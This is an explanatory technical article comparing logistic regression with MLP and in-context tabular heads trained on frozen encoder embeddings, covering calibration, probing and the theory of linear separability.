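# Logistic regression or a neural head on frozen embeddings: when does a more complex classifier help?

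## What is being compared when a classifier is trained on frozen embeddings?

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a sound recording, into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. Its developers have usually trained it on far more data than a single user could collect. To use it for a new classification task, a user runs labelled examples through the encoder and trains a small classifier, called the head, on the resulting embeddings. The encoder is frozen if its weights stay the same while the head is trained.

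The most familiar head is logistic regression, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. A small neural network can replace it and separate classes that no weighted sum can, but it has more parameters to fit and more settings to get right, and it may not classify new inputs better. Comparisons of the two are easy to misread because the neural head may receive either the same embedding as logistic regression or more of the encoder's output. In the second case, a higher score may have little to do with the neural head's greater flexibility.

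### From input to prediction

Most current encoders are transformers, which split an input into tokens and compute a vector for each one. Tokens are patches in an image, word pieces in a text and short stretches of time in a recording. For an input with $T$ tokens, the last layer returns $T$ vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, each with $d$ entries. A width of $d = 768$ is common. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven encoders across images, text and audio, and five of them have this width.

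Logistic regression needs one vector of fixed length, so something has to reduce the $T$ vectors to one. That step is pooling. The plainest rule takes the average,

$$z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t,$$

and *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) applies it to audio and visual encoders alike. Many transformers also carry an extra token, written CLS, whose final vector serves as a summary of the whole input, and users can take that vector instead. Either way the reduction is steep. A square image 224 pixels wide, cut into 16-pixel patches, yields 196 patch tokens. At width 768 that makes 150,528 numbers, and the head gets 768.

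Users then normally standardise each entry of the embedding by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training examples alone. The head turns the standardised vector into a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability.

Because the encoder never changes, a researcher can run it over the data once, store the vectors, and fit any number of heads to them. This takes very little compute. For a text encoder with 250 million parameters, the full run of linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers on GLUE, a standard set of English-language tasks, takes less than five minutes on one H100 GPU, according to *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026).

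### Logistic regression and the MLP head

With $C$ classes, logistic regression has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot z + b_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} \exp(w_k \cdot z + b_k)}.$$

The boundary between any two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal. Both scores are weighted sums of the same numbers, so the boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in 768). This is why papers call logistic regression a linear head or linear probe. Linear support vector machines and ridge classifiers also have flat boundaries but fit them differently.

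Fitting the head to $N$ labelled examples means minimising

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid z_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \lVert w_c \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is larger when the classifier gives the true class a lower probability. An example whose true class gets 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one whose true class gets 1% adds about 4.6. The second term is the L2 penalty, which increases the loss when weights are large. It matters because, with few labels and 768 dimensions, flat boundaries can often separate the training examples perfectly. Doubling every weight and bias then raises the confidence of every correct answer and lowers the loss. Doubling them again lowers it further, so without a penalty there is no finite best solution. The penalty stops this growth and favours solutions that spread their weight over many features. A very large $\lambda$ shrinks the weights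 too much and pushes every prediction towards the overall class frequencies.

The right penalty strength, $\lambda$, depends on the data. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tried 45 values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{5}$ and chose among them using validation data. The widely used Python library scikit-learn applies regularization by default, according to its *sklearn.linear model.LogisticRegression* documentation page, so people often apply a penalty without thinking about it. The library's setting C is the inverse of the usual penalty strength, according to HTW Dresden's course page *Logistic Regression*, so a higher C means a weaker penalty.

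An MLP head, short for multilayer perceptron, puts at least one hidden layer between the embedding and the class scores. With a single hidden layer,

$$h = \phi(W_1 z + b_1), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2 h + b_2),$$

where $\phi$ acts on each entry separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand formula is logistic regression again, applied to $h$ instead of $z$, so an MLP head amounts to logistic regression on features that it has built for itself. All of its extra flexibility comes from $\phi$. Without it the two layers would multiply out to one matrix, $W_2 W_1$, and the head would be linear after all. The design is old: Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, trace it to Rosenblatt's work of 1958, where the hidden layers kept their random starting weights.

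The two heads also behave differently in training. The loss of logistic regression is convex, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, and two people who use the same embeddings and the same positive $\lambda$ will get the same classifier if both run it to convergence. With an MLP head, by contrast, the result can depend on the random starting weights, the learning rate and when training stops.

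For a 768-dimensional embedding and 10 classes, the sizes work out as follows.

| Head | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 768 × 10 weights + 10 biases | 7,690 |
| MLP, 512 hidden units | (768 × 512 + 512) + (512 × 10 + 10) | 398,858 |

The MLP head has about 52 times as many parameters as logistic regression. With 100 labelled examples per class, or 1,000 in all, it has roughly 400 parameters per example. Logistic regression has nearly eight, which is already enough to overfit.

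### Alternatives to a head on one vector

An attention head takes in all the token vectors, learns how much weight to give each, and classifies the weighted result. (It is different from the attention heads inside a transformer.) It can help because a single summary vector can understate what an encoder has learned. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) argues that some pretraining methods don't train the encoder to produce a good global summary and leave useful information spread across the patches.

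Parameter counts are a poor guide here. The simplest attention pooling in that paper's survey adds only as many parameters as the encoder's width (768 in the example above), but it gives the classifier access to every token. The attention head in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) has about 15.9 million parameters, roughly 40 times as many as the MLP head in the table, but only about 5% as many as the encoders beneath it.

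*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) separates access from flexibility fairly cleanly by putting four heads on the same frozen image encoder: a linear head on the averaged patches, a linear head on the CLS vector, a minimal attention head, and the same attention head with an MLP block before its final linear layer. Going from averaged patches to the minimal attention head changes how the classifier accesses the tokens. Adding the MLP block then gives it more flexibility in using them.

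In-context tabular heads need no training on the task. TabPFN, the best-known example, is a network pretrained on synthetic tables. It takes the labelled and unlabelled embeddings as rows of a table and returns class probabilities for the unlabelled rows in a single forward pass, without changing any weights. Zhang and colleagues ran a same-features comparison, in which TabPFN and eight other heads received the same reduced embeddings and only the head differed.

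Fine-tuning updates some or all of the encoder's weights for the task. It takes much more compute than training a head on frozen embeddings. It also changes the features, so a gain from fine-tuning is not evidence that a more complex head would have helped on the frozen embeddings.

### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration error

Accuracy is the share of test inputs whose top-scoring class is correct. When some classes are rare, researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares correct in each class.

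AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier's scores order the examples. For a two-class task, it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With more classes, a common procedure is to compute AUROC for each class against the rest and take the mean. *CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of medical image encoders, uses this procedure.

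Calibration concerns whether the probabilities mean what they appear to mean: of all predictions made with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the share of predictions in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr| .$$

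Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is now the number of test examples. Zhang et al. and Lin et al. both use 15 bins of equal width. A bin that holds a fifth of the predictions, with average confidence 95% and accuracy 85%, adds 0.02 to the total, and a lower total is better.

A classifier can be highly accurate but poorly calibrated. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an audio encoder to recognise spoken digits from 50 examples per class, accuracy reached 98.7% but ECE was 0.79. The classifier was almost always right, yet it gave its answers a probability of only about 20%. They attribute this to early stopping, which ended training once validation accuracy levelled off, before the classifier's confidence had risen to match its accuracy.

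### Ranking encoders, deploying a classifier, reading a label

If an MLP head beats logistic regression by three points on the same embeddings, whether the gain matters depends on why you trained a head.

Some studies train a classifier on frozen embeddings to find out which encoder is best. The practice grew out of early work on image networks, in which researchers extracted fixed features from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted support vector machines or logistic regression to them for new tasks. Kornblith and colleagues compared 16 networks systematically by fitting L2-penalised logistic regression to the features from the layer before the output on each of 12 datasets. The networks' ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with their average accuracy on the new tasks.

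That figure is for networks the team retrained under identical settings. With publicly available versions, the correlation fell to 0.37 and was no longer statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced the difference to training choices such as label smoothing and dropout, which barely changed ImageNet accuracy but made the features much less useful to logistic regression. Fine-tuning the networks mostly removed this effect. So ranking networks by linear-head accuracy measures how well their features suit a linear head, which is only one part of their overall quality.

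When encoders are being compared, the head has to be the same for each one, so that none gains from a larger or better-matched head. It need not be the strongest head available. Lin and colleagues use logistic regression for all 15 of their encoder families, and use a two-layer MLP to check whether the choice of head matters. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* also holds its attention head fixed across encoders for this reason.

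Others need a working classifier, so a three-point gain is equally useful to them whatever its source. They can use any head or fine-tune the encoder. Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*, sorted statements from French accident reports into four roles, such as the work situation or the reported consequence. A model based on word frequencies reached an average balanced accuracy of 75.0%, frozen text representations 76.9%, and fine-tuned encoders about 85.7%. Freezing the encoder lowered accuracy by nearly nine points, which a team would not discover by comparing only heads on frozen features. Calibration also matters more in deployment, because a doctor or a safety officer may have to decide which predictions to check by hand.

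The remaining purpose is to find out whether a label can be read from a representation. The classifier is then a measuring tool, and nobody intends to use its predictions. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) recounts how Köhn (2015) and Gupta et al. (2015) trained classifiers on word embeddings to see which grammatical and semantic properties the embeddings held. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to image networks and gave the linear "probe" its name. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each of many depths of a trained network, without letting the probes influence the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error on ImageNet fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, with almost no increases along the way.

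A later layer is computed from an earlier one, so it cannot contain more information about the label. Instead, the label becomes more *linearly accessible* with depth, meaning that a linear head can predict it better from the features with the labelled data at hand. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion, shown once as an image and once as a page of raw hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person could recognise the lion in time to run only from the image.

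A successful probe is weaker evidence about the encoder than it seems. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a network with random, untrained weights and found that a linear readout could recover the two underlying variables almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

Researchers have also disagreed about how complex a probing classifier should be. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, cited in Belinkov's review, preferred linear probes because a more complex probe may infer features that the original network never uses. Pimentel and colleagues argued for the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the representation contains. By their argument, the MLP head's three-point lead comes from information that logistic regression failed to extract, whereas by Hupkes and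 colleagues' argument, it may come from features that the head inferred itself.

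## Does logistic regression match a neural head when both read the same vector?

An MLP head usually scores within about a percentage point of logistic regression when both are trained on the same embeddings with at least a hundred labelled examples per class. With only a handful of labels per class, the MLP tends to do worse. The evidence covers photographs, text, sound, viral proteins, particle collisions and grammar, though part of the agreement comes from tasks so easy that no head could have scored much higher than logistic regression.

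### Nine heads on the same embeddings

Zhang and colleagues built the largest same-features comparison around TabPFN, the network pretrained on synthetic tables. They made 22,820 small classification tasks, or episodes, from 14 public datasets and 11 frozen encoders. Each episode has 2, 5 or 10 classes and between 5 and 1,000 labelled examples per class, with up to 100 more per class for testing.

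The number of features also varies, from 8 to 96 or as many as the data allow. Principal component analysis (PCA) produces these features by replacing the standardised embedding with a smaller set of weighted sums that keep as much of its variance as possible. Nine heads receive the same reduced vectors and the same split into training and test examples: TabPFN, logistic regression, a two-layer MLP, a linear support vector machine, k-nearest neighbours (which classifies an example by its closest training examples) and four methods that combine many decision trees.

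Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine heads by accuracy in every episode and averaged the ranks. Logistic regression averaged 3.20, TabPFN 3.27, the linear support vector machine 3.96, the MLP 4.60 and nearest neighbours 5.02. The tree methods averaged between 5.53 and 7.05.

The order of the top two means little because both ranks have a standard deviation of about 2 and depend on the mix of episodes. Ranks also don't show how large a difference is. A two-class episode has at most 200 test examples, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by at least half a percentage point, and that can be enough to move a head up a place.

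Accuracies are more informative, and they show that the MLP's problem is mostly a shortage of labels. In the ten-class episodes, it trailed logistic regression by 3.2 points with 5 or 20 labels per class and by half a point with 50 or 100, but led by 0.3 points with 400 or 1,000. Averaged over all label counts, the MLP also fell further behind as the number of features grew, from 0.5 points with 8 or 16 features to 2.4 points with 64 or 96. Overfitting would produce both trends, since each additional feature gives every hidden unit another weight to fit.

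A lack of flexibility can't explain why an MLP scores below logistic regression. For the ReLU function $\phi$ and any number $s$,

$$\phi(s) - \phi(-s) = s .$$

A hidden layer with two units per class can therefore pass the scores of logistic regression through unchanged. If an MLP of that width does worse than logistic regression on test data, the fitting procedure has produced a different solution.

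*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN v2 as a frozen encoder and fits heads of increasing size to its last-layer features. Over ten datasets, the linear head averaged 71.9%, an MLP with one hidden layer 69.5%, and MLPs with two to four hidden layers 59% to 60%. The paper concludes that the features hold no class structure beyond what a linear head recovers. But a drop of more than ten points is better evidence of overfitting, which the paper also suggests. Badly overfitted heads can't show whether a well-fitted one would have found more structure. The experiment also used a single random seed.

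### Where TabPFN led

TabPFN fits no weights to the task, but it still needs labelled examples as input. With five labels per class, its accuracy averaged 74.2%, compared with 78.7% for logistic regression, and it also trailed the linear support vector machine, nearest neighbours and the MLP. With 50 or more labels per class, it led or tied, and its average accuracy peaked at 87.4%.

TabPFN's performance also depended on the number of features. It had the best mean accuracy with 8 or 16 features, but logistic regression was slightly more accurate with 32. From 48 features onwards, TabPFN became less likely to rank first, and with every available feature it almost never did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the full embedding exceeds TabPFN's effective capacity.

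The team measured how often TabPFN was the best choice outright by comparing it with the highest-scoring of the other eight heads in each episode. This comparison is demanding because the other head is picked after the test scores are known. If all nine heads were interchangeable, TabPFN would win about one episode in nine. With ten classes, it won more than half of the episodes from 50 labels per class upwards, peaking at 64% to 66%. With five classes, it levelled off near half from 100 labels per class, and with two classes it never reached that level.

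TabPFN was also more robust to wrong labels. Its win rate rose when 10% or 20% of the training labels were changed at random, in tests on one dataset and encoder each for images, text and audio. At 20% noise, it won more than half the episodes even on the full set of features, as long as it had at least 50 labels per class.

The lead might be smaller in practice, because the comparison forces every head to use compressed features. With ten classes, 100 labels per class and 96 features, TabPFN reached 91.3% and logistic regression 89.7%, a gap of 1.6 points with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. But logistic regression can also use the whole embedding, and it then reached 91.4%. At 1,000 labels per class, it scored 97.0% on the whole embedding, against 97.2% for TabPFN on 96 features. Although the two heads read different vectors in these comparisons, this is the choice a user has.

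The MLP's small advantage at this setting is just as fragile. On 96 features it beat logistic regression by 0.3 points (90.0% against 89.7%), but on the whole embedding it reached 91.0%, against 91.4% for logistic regression. The whole-embedding scores are averages over different numbers of random seeds, three for the MLP and five for logistic regression.

Other in-context tabular heads did at least as well as TabPFN. In a separate run with ten classes, 100 labels per class and 96 features, TabDPT reached 91.4% and TabICL v2 91.3%, compared with 90.5% for the TabPFN version used in the main study and 88.9% for logistic regression. Two newer TabPFN releases scored lower than the main study's version, at 89.6% and 90.1%.

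### Calibration before and after temperature scaling

TabPFN's clearest advantage was in its predicted probabilities. It had the best average rank on expected calibration error (ECE) and on negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the log loss that logistic regression minimises in training, here averaged over the test examples. Zhang and colleagues report an ECE 2.1 to 5.3 times lower than the average of the other eight heads, but that average includes some very poor performers, such as random forest, with an ECE of 0.256. TabPFN's ECE was lower than that of logistic regression or the MLP by a factor of two or a little more.

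A simple correction closes most of that gap. Temperature scaling divides all the class scores $s_c$ by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(s_c / T)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k / T)} .$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The top-scoring class doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. The team chose $T$ by five-fold cross-validation on the training examples, which requires no extra labels. The results below are for ten classes, 100 labels per class and 96 features.

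| Head | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.537 | 0.319 |
| MLP | 0.054 | 0.020 | 0.422 | 0.315 |
| TabPFN | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.261 | 0.256 |

After scaling, logistic regression and the MLP had a lower ECE than TabPFN without scaling. TabPFN still had a lower NLL, which also depends on how accurate a head is and whether it assigns lower confidence to doubtful cases.

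Temperature scaling also reverses the ranking of the MLP and logistic regression on NLL. With 400 labels per class, the MLP was much worse before scaling (0.424 against 0.293) but slightly better after it (0.245 against 0.250). The errors in the MLP's probabilities could mostly be fixed by adjusting a single parameter, the temperature, so comparing the heads on raw loss would have wrongly favored logistic regression.

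Another measure is the size of a classifier's prediction set, a list of classes built to contain the right one with a chosen probability, here 90%. Shorter lists are more useful. With a randomised procedure that sometimes drops the last class added, TabPFN and logistic regression both averaged 1.39 of the ten classes and the MLP 1.40. With the standard procedure, TabPFN's sets averaged 5.5 classes, compared with 1.7 for nearest neighbours, mostly because the standard procedure always keeps the last class it adds, even when it needs only a small part of that class's probability.

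### Heads on adapted encoders

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a better head still helps after the encoder has been adapted to the task. They used one encoder and one dataset each for images, text and audio, and adapted the encoder either by full fine-tuning or with LoRA, which trains small additions to the attention layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. They trained a linear head alongside each encoder, then replaced that head with TabPFN, which received 64 PCA features from the adapted encoder.

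Replacing the linear head with a neural one matched or improved accuracy in 29 of 32 configurations. The average gain was 14.1 points where the linear head had scored below 70%, 1.6 points where it had scored between 70% and 90%, and 0.4 points where it had scored above 90%.

Changing the encoder could matter more than changing the head. The task was to recognise spoken digits using CLAP, an audio encoder trained on general sounds. With 20 labels per class, a linear head on the frozen encoder reached 53.9% and TabPFN reached 76.4%. Adapting the encoder using LoRA, with its own linear head, reached 92.5%, and TabPFN on the LoRA features reached 94.8%.

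The 14-point gains probably overstate what TabPFN adds. The linear head trained on 80% of the labels and used the rest to decide when to stop, while TabPFN used all of them. Training also stopped early and used a small learning rate, so the linear head may have been far from its best solution. On frozen Mini-ImageNet features with five labels per class, a linear head trained this way scored 87.2%, against 93.9% for TabPFN. In the main study, which fitted logistic regression with a standard library routine, the linear head led by 4.5 points at five labels per class. The two results cover different datasets, so they don't isolate the effect of fitting, but a reversal that large makes fitting a likely cause. The experiment didn't include a converged logistic regression on the adapted features, which would have tested this directly.

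Calibration followed the same pattern as on frozen features. The fine-tuned spoken-digit classifier was far less confident than it was accurate, and temperature scaling alone cut its ECE from 0.795 to 0.016. With temperature scaling applied to every head and only 80% of the labels given to TabPFN, the trained heads and TabPFN had similar ECE, though TabPFN still had slightly lower NLL on images and audio.

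### Proteins, particle decays and grammar

Studies in narrower fields give similar results, with some exceptions. *Protein language model embeddings improve HIV drug resistance prediction* (Farquhar, 2026) tested whether a classifier can tell from a viral protein sequence if the virus resists a given drug. The encoder was ESM-2, a 650-million-parameter network trained on protein sequences, and the data covered 18 drugs and 6,308 sequences. In five-fold cross-validation, logistic regression on the frozen embeddings had the highest mean AUROC (0.935), followed by a small MLP (0.923), XGBoost (0.918) and random forest (0.910). The two tree methods used a PCA-reduced version of the embeddings, so only logistic regression and the MLP received the same input.

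Farquhar infers that the embeddings already make resistance linearly separable and that a complex classifier adds noise. Overfitting would also produce these scores. An MLP with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units on a 1,280-dimensional embedding has about 344,000 parameters, but no drug had more than 2,270 sequences.

The paper also reports 0.973 for frozen ESM-2 features, in a separate comparison with fine-tuning, which reached 0.979. According to the figure caption, that comparison covers "representative drugs", so the 0.973 isn't comparable with 0.935, the average over all 18 drugs.

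Even the all-drug results vary. In another part of the paper, logistic regression on averaged ESM-2 embeddings scores 0.942 over the 18 drugs, 0.007 above the figure in the comparison of heads. That unexplained difference is more than half the gap between logistic regression and the MLP. XGBoost with no embedding, only a list of which positions had mutated, reached 0.955, so even the best head on an embedding can lose to a model given a simpler description of the input.

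Particle physics offers a harder task with far more data. Physicists use BESIII, a detector at an electron–positron collider in Beijing, to study particles including the J/ψ, which can decay in many ways. In *CLEAR*, Chen, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on simulated decays, then used its frozen event vectors to predict which of 100 decay channels had produced each event. Logistic regression reached 68.45%, a two-layer MLP 69.06%, a three-layer MLP 68.96% and nearest neighbours 64.45%. On average F1, which weights rare and common channels equally, the three-layer MLP scored slightly below logistic regression.

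Nearly a third of the predictions were wrong, so there was ample room for one head to outperform another. Chen and colleagues conclude that the frozen representation limited accuracy more than the depth of the classifier did. Their fine-tuning results support this conclusion, since updating the whole encoder raised accuracy to 71.91%. When they pretrained on ten million events instead of two million, the fine-tuned model gained another 2.6 points, while an MLP on the frozen vectors gained 0.2.

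The near-tie is due to how the encoder was pretrained. It learned to place events from the same decay channel close together, using the same channel labels that the heads later had to predict, so a hidden layer had less to add. Without that part of the pretraining, logistic regression fell to 61.90% and the two-layer MLP to 64.62%, and the MLP's lead grew from about 0.6 points to 2.7.

*When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) compares the two heads on an encoder with random weights. Replacing the linear head with an MLP improved accuracy on eight of nine datasets. On Heartbeat, accuracy rose from 66.63% to 73.37%, just above three pretrained encoders with the same MLP head. A neural head seems to help most when pretraining has done the least to fit the features to the task.

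*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) found almost no difference between heads. The study covers 247 tasks in 42 languages. Each task is to predict a grammatical property of one word in a sentence, such as the tense of "read". Every task had 2,000 training and 200 test examples, and the team averaged results over ten random seeds. The default head was an MLP with 50 hidden units. Two linear heads, a wider MLP and an MLP with two hidden layers all came within 0.25 points of it on average.

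The input was not exactly the same for every head. Each head received one vector for the target word, a weighted sum of the encoder's layers, but it learned the 13 weights during training, so the weights could have differed slightly between heads. A head could also have helped on some languages and hurt on others without changing the average over 247 tasks. Small differences would be hard to detect on a single task, because the standard error is about two points with 200 test examples and 90% accuracy.

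The table puts the direct comparisons side by side. All figures are accuracies except those for HIV.

| Comparison | Linear head | MLP head | MLP minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 10 classes, 5 or 20 labels per class | 81.2% | 78.0% | −3.2 points |
| Same study, 50 or 100 labels per class | 85.3% | 84.8% | −0.5 points |
| Same study, 400 or 1,000 labels per class | 90.3% | 90.6% | +0.3 points |
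| Farquhar, HIV resistance, 18 drugs | 0.935 AUROC | 0.923 AUROC | −0.012 |
| Chen and colleagues, 100 decay channels | 68.45% | 69.06% | +0.61 points |
| Same study, no channel labels in pretraining | 61.90% | 64.62% | +2.72 points |
| Acs and colleagues, 247 grammar tasks | within 0.25 points of the MLP | 90.4% and 91.8% (two encoders) | under 0.25 points either way |

### Easy tasks make heads look alike

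Some of this agreement is a ceiling effect, because heads score about the same when the task leaves almost no errors to remove. If logistic regression gets 99% on 1,000 test examples, it makes ten mistakes. A neural head that makes only five gains just half a percentage point.

Many episodes in the large study were like this. In 57% of the study's episodes, at least one of the eight heads other than TabPFN reached 90%. TabPFN beat the best of the eight in only 17% of these easy episodes, compared with 38% of the hard ones, where the best scored below 70%. Its lead was at most 0.5 points in 90% of the easy episodes and at most 3.2 points in 90% of the hard ones.

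The same pattern appears across individual datasets. With ten classes, 100 labels per class and 96 features, TabPFN and logistic regression differed by only 0.1 points on Mini-ImageNet, where both scored about 99%. TabPFN led by 74.9% to 69.6% on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, and by 77.3% to 74.1% on Speech Commands, a set of short spoken words. Those two datasets account for about three-quarters of TabPFN's average lead of 1.6 points at this setting, so the average is too high for Mini-ImageNet and too low for the two harder datasets.

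Logistic regression and a neural head can perform similarly even on a difficult task, as they do on the particle decays. An MLP may help if the remaining errors come from a curved class boundary, but no head will help if the vector lacks the information needed to tell the classes apart.

### How close counts as a match

In the large study, Zhang and colleagues fitted all eight of TabPFN's rivals with their libraries' standard routines, without searching for better settings. A search over width, learning rate and penalty might well improve the MLP, especially with few labels, where it fell furthest behind. It might improve logistic regression too. With five labels per class, though, there is very little data for choosing between settings. The average rank of 4.60 therefore describes an untuned MLP, and we don't know how a carefully tuned one would do. The closest these studies come to a search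 is Acs and colleagues' trial of four alternative heads, which barely changed the average.

The size of a gap also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of errors removed. For the particle decays, the MLP's 0.61-point lead removes about 2% of logistic regression's errors. In the large study, at 1,000 labels per class and 96 features, the MLP scored 96.5% and logistic regression 96.2%. That lead is half as large in points but removes about 8% of logistic regression's errors. Someone checking every misclassified case by hand would notice the second difference sooner.

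Differences this small may also be noise. Neither Farquhar nor Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty interval for the gap between their linear and MLP heads. In the large study, with 100 labels per class and 96 features, logistic regression trailed TabPFN by 0.8 to 2.4 points and the MLP trailed it by 0.9 to 1.7. These intervals overlap too much to favor either head. The overlap doesn't show that the two are equal, because that would require deciding beforehand how large a gap would matter.

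## Why can a linear boundary be enough, and when does it fail?

A linear head is enough when the encoder has placed the classes on opposite sides of a flat boundary. It fails when the label depends on a combination of features that the encoder hasn't computed. Common pretraining methods push encoders towards linear separation, but only for certain layers and labels. A linear head can also fail because of how a researcher defined the label.

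### Exclusive-or

Suppose an embedding has two entries. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if a phrase contains "bad" and 0 if it contains "good". The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the phrase contains "not" and 0 otherwise. A phrase is negative when exactly one entry is 1, a rule called exclusive or (XOR).

| Phrase | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | Negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| not good | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
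| bad | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

A linear head computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and calls the phrase negative if the score is above zero. Whatever the weights,

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = w_1 + w_2 + 2b = s(0,1) + s(1,0).$$

To classify all four phrases correctly, a linear head would need the sum on the left to be below zero and the sum on the right to be above zero, so no linear head can do it. The course chapter *The XOR Problem* proves this geometrically by placing the four phrases at the corners of a square and drawing a line between the two corners in each class. A straight boundary that separated the classes would have one of these lines on each side, but this is impossible because the lines cross at the centre.

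A straight line can still get three of the four phrases right, but logistic regression doesn't find such a line when the four are equally common. A phrase's margin is its score if the phrase is negative and minus its score if it isn't, so a correct answer has a positive margin. By the equation above, the four margins always add up to zero, and because the log loss is convex, its average is lowest when every margin is zero. The best fit therefore has weights of zero and gives every phrase a probability of 50%. Least squares gives the same result. In the programming exercises *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, the fitted line outputs 0.5 everywhere.

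An MLP head needs only two hidden units. With the ReLU function $\phi$, the formula

$$\phi(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\phi(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four phrases, in the order of the table. A linear head can do the same if it receives the product as a third feature, because exclusive-or equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. Grosse and Ba, in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a set of lecture slides, use this example to show how an added feature can rescue a linear classifier.

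Adding every product isn't practical for a real embedding. With 768 entries, there are 294,528 products of two different entries, and most would be useless for any given label. An MLP head can learn the few combinations it needs, but finding them takes labelled examples. The encoder may also have computed the useful combinations already. If a text encoder's later layers combine "not" with the word that follows and store the overall sentiment in the embedding, a linear head can use it directly.

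### When the best boundary is flat

Sometimes a flat boundary is the best that any head could find. Suppose the embeddings in each of two classes follow a normal distribution, with different centres $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so that the two clouds have the same shape and orientation. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of class 1 are

$$\log\frac{p(1 \mid z)}{p(0 \mid z)} = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} z + \text{constant}.$$

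This is a weighted sum of the entries of $z$, which is the form that logistic regression fits. An MLP head could match logistic regression here but could not outperform it, no matter how many labels it was trained on. If the classes overlap heavily, both heads make many errors but still perform equally.

If the clouds have different shapes, the log odds gain another term,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, z^{\top}\left(\Sigma_0^{-1} - \Sigma_1^{-1}\right) z ,$$

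which contains squares and products of the entries, and the best boundary curves. The extreme case is a tight cloud inside a wide one with the same centre. Logistic regression then has no reason to prefer any direction, while an MLP head can draw a closed boundary around the tight cloud.

### Cover's theorem and the perfect training fit

High dimension makes flat boundaries more powerful than drawings in two dimensions suggest. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of dividing $N$ points into two classes a flat boundary can achieve. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, state the result for boundaries through the origin in $d$ dimensions:

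$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The theorem requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. A bias allows the boundary to not pass through the origin. Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing* that adding a bias is the same as adding one dimension, since the bias acts as a weight on an extra entry that always equals 1.

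For four points in a plane, $d$ is therefore 3 and the formula gives $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ separable labellings out of 16. When the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no line can separate are exclusive-or and its opposite.

The proof works by adding one point at a time, as Orhan (2014) shows in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. Take any labelling of the first $N$ points that a boundary can separate. If some separating boundary passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that count twice is $C(N, d-1)$. This gives

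$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1),$$

and repeating the step leads to the formula.

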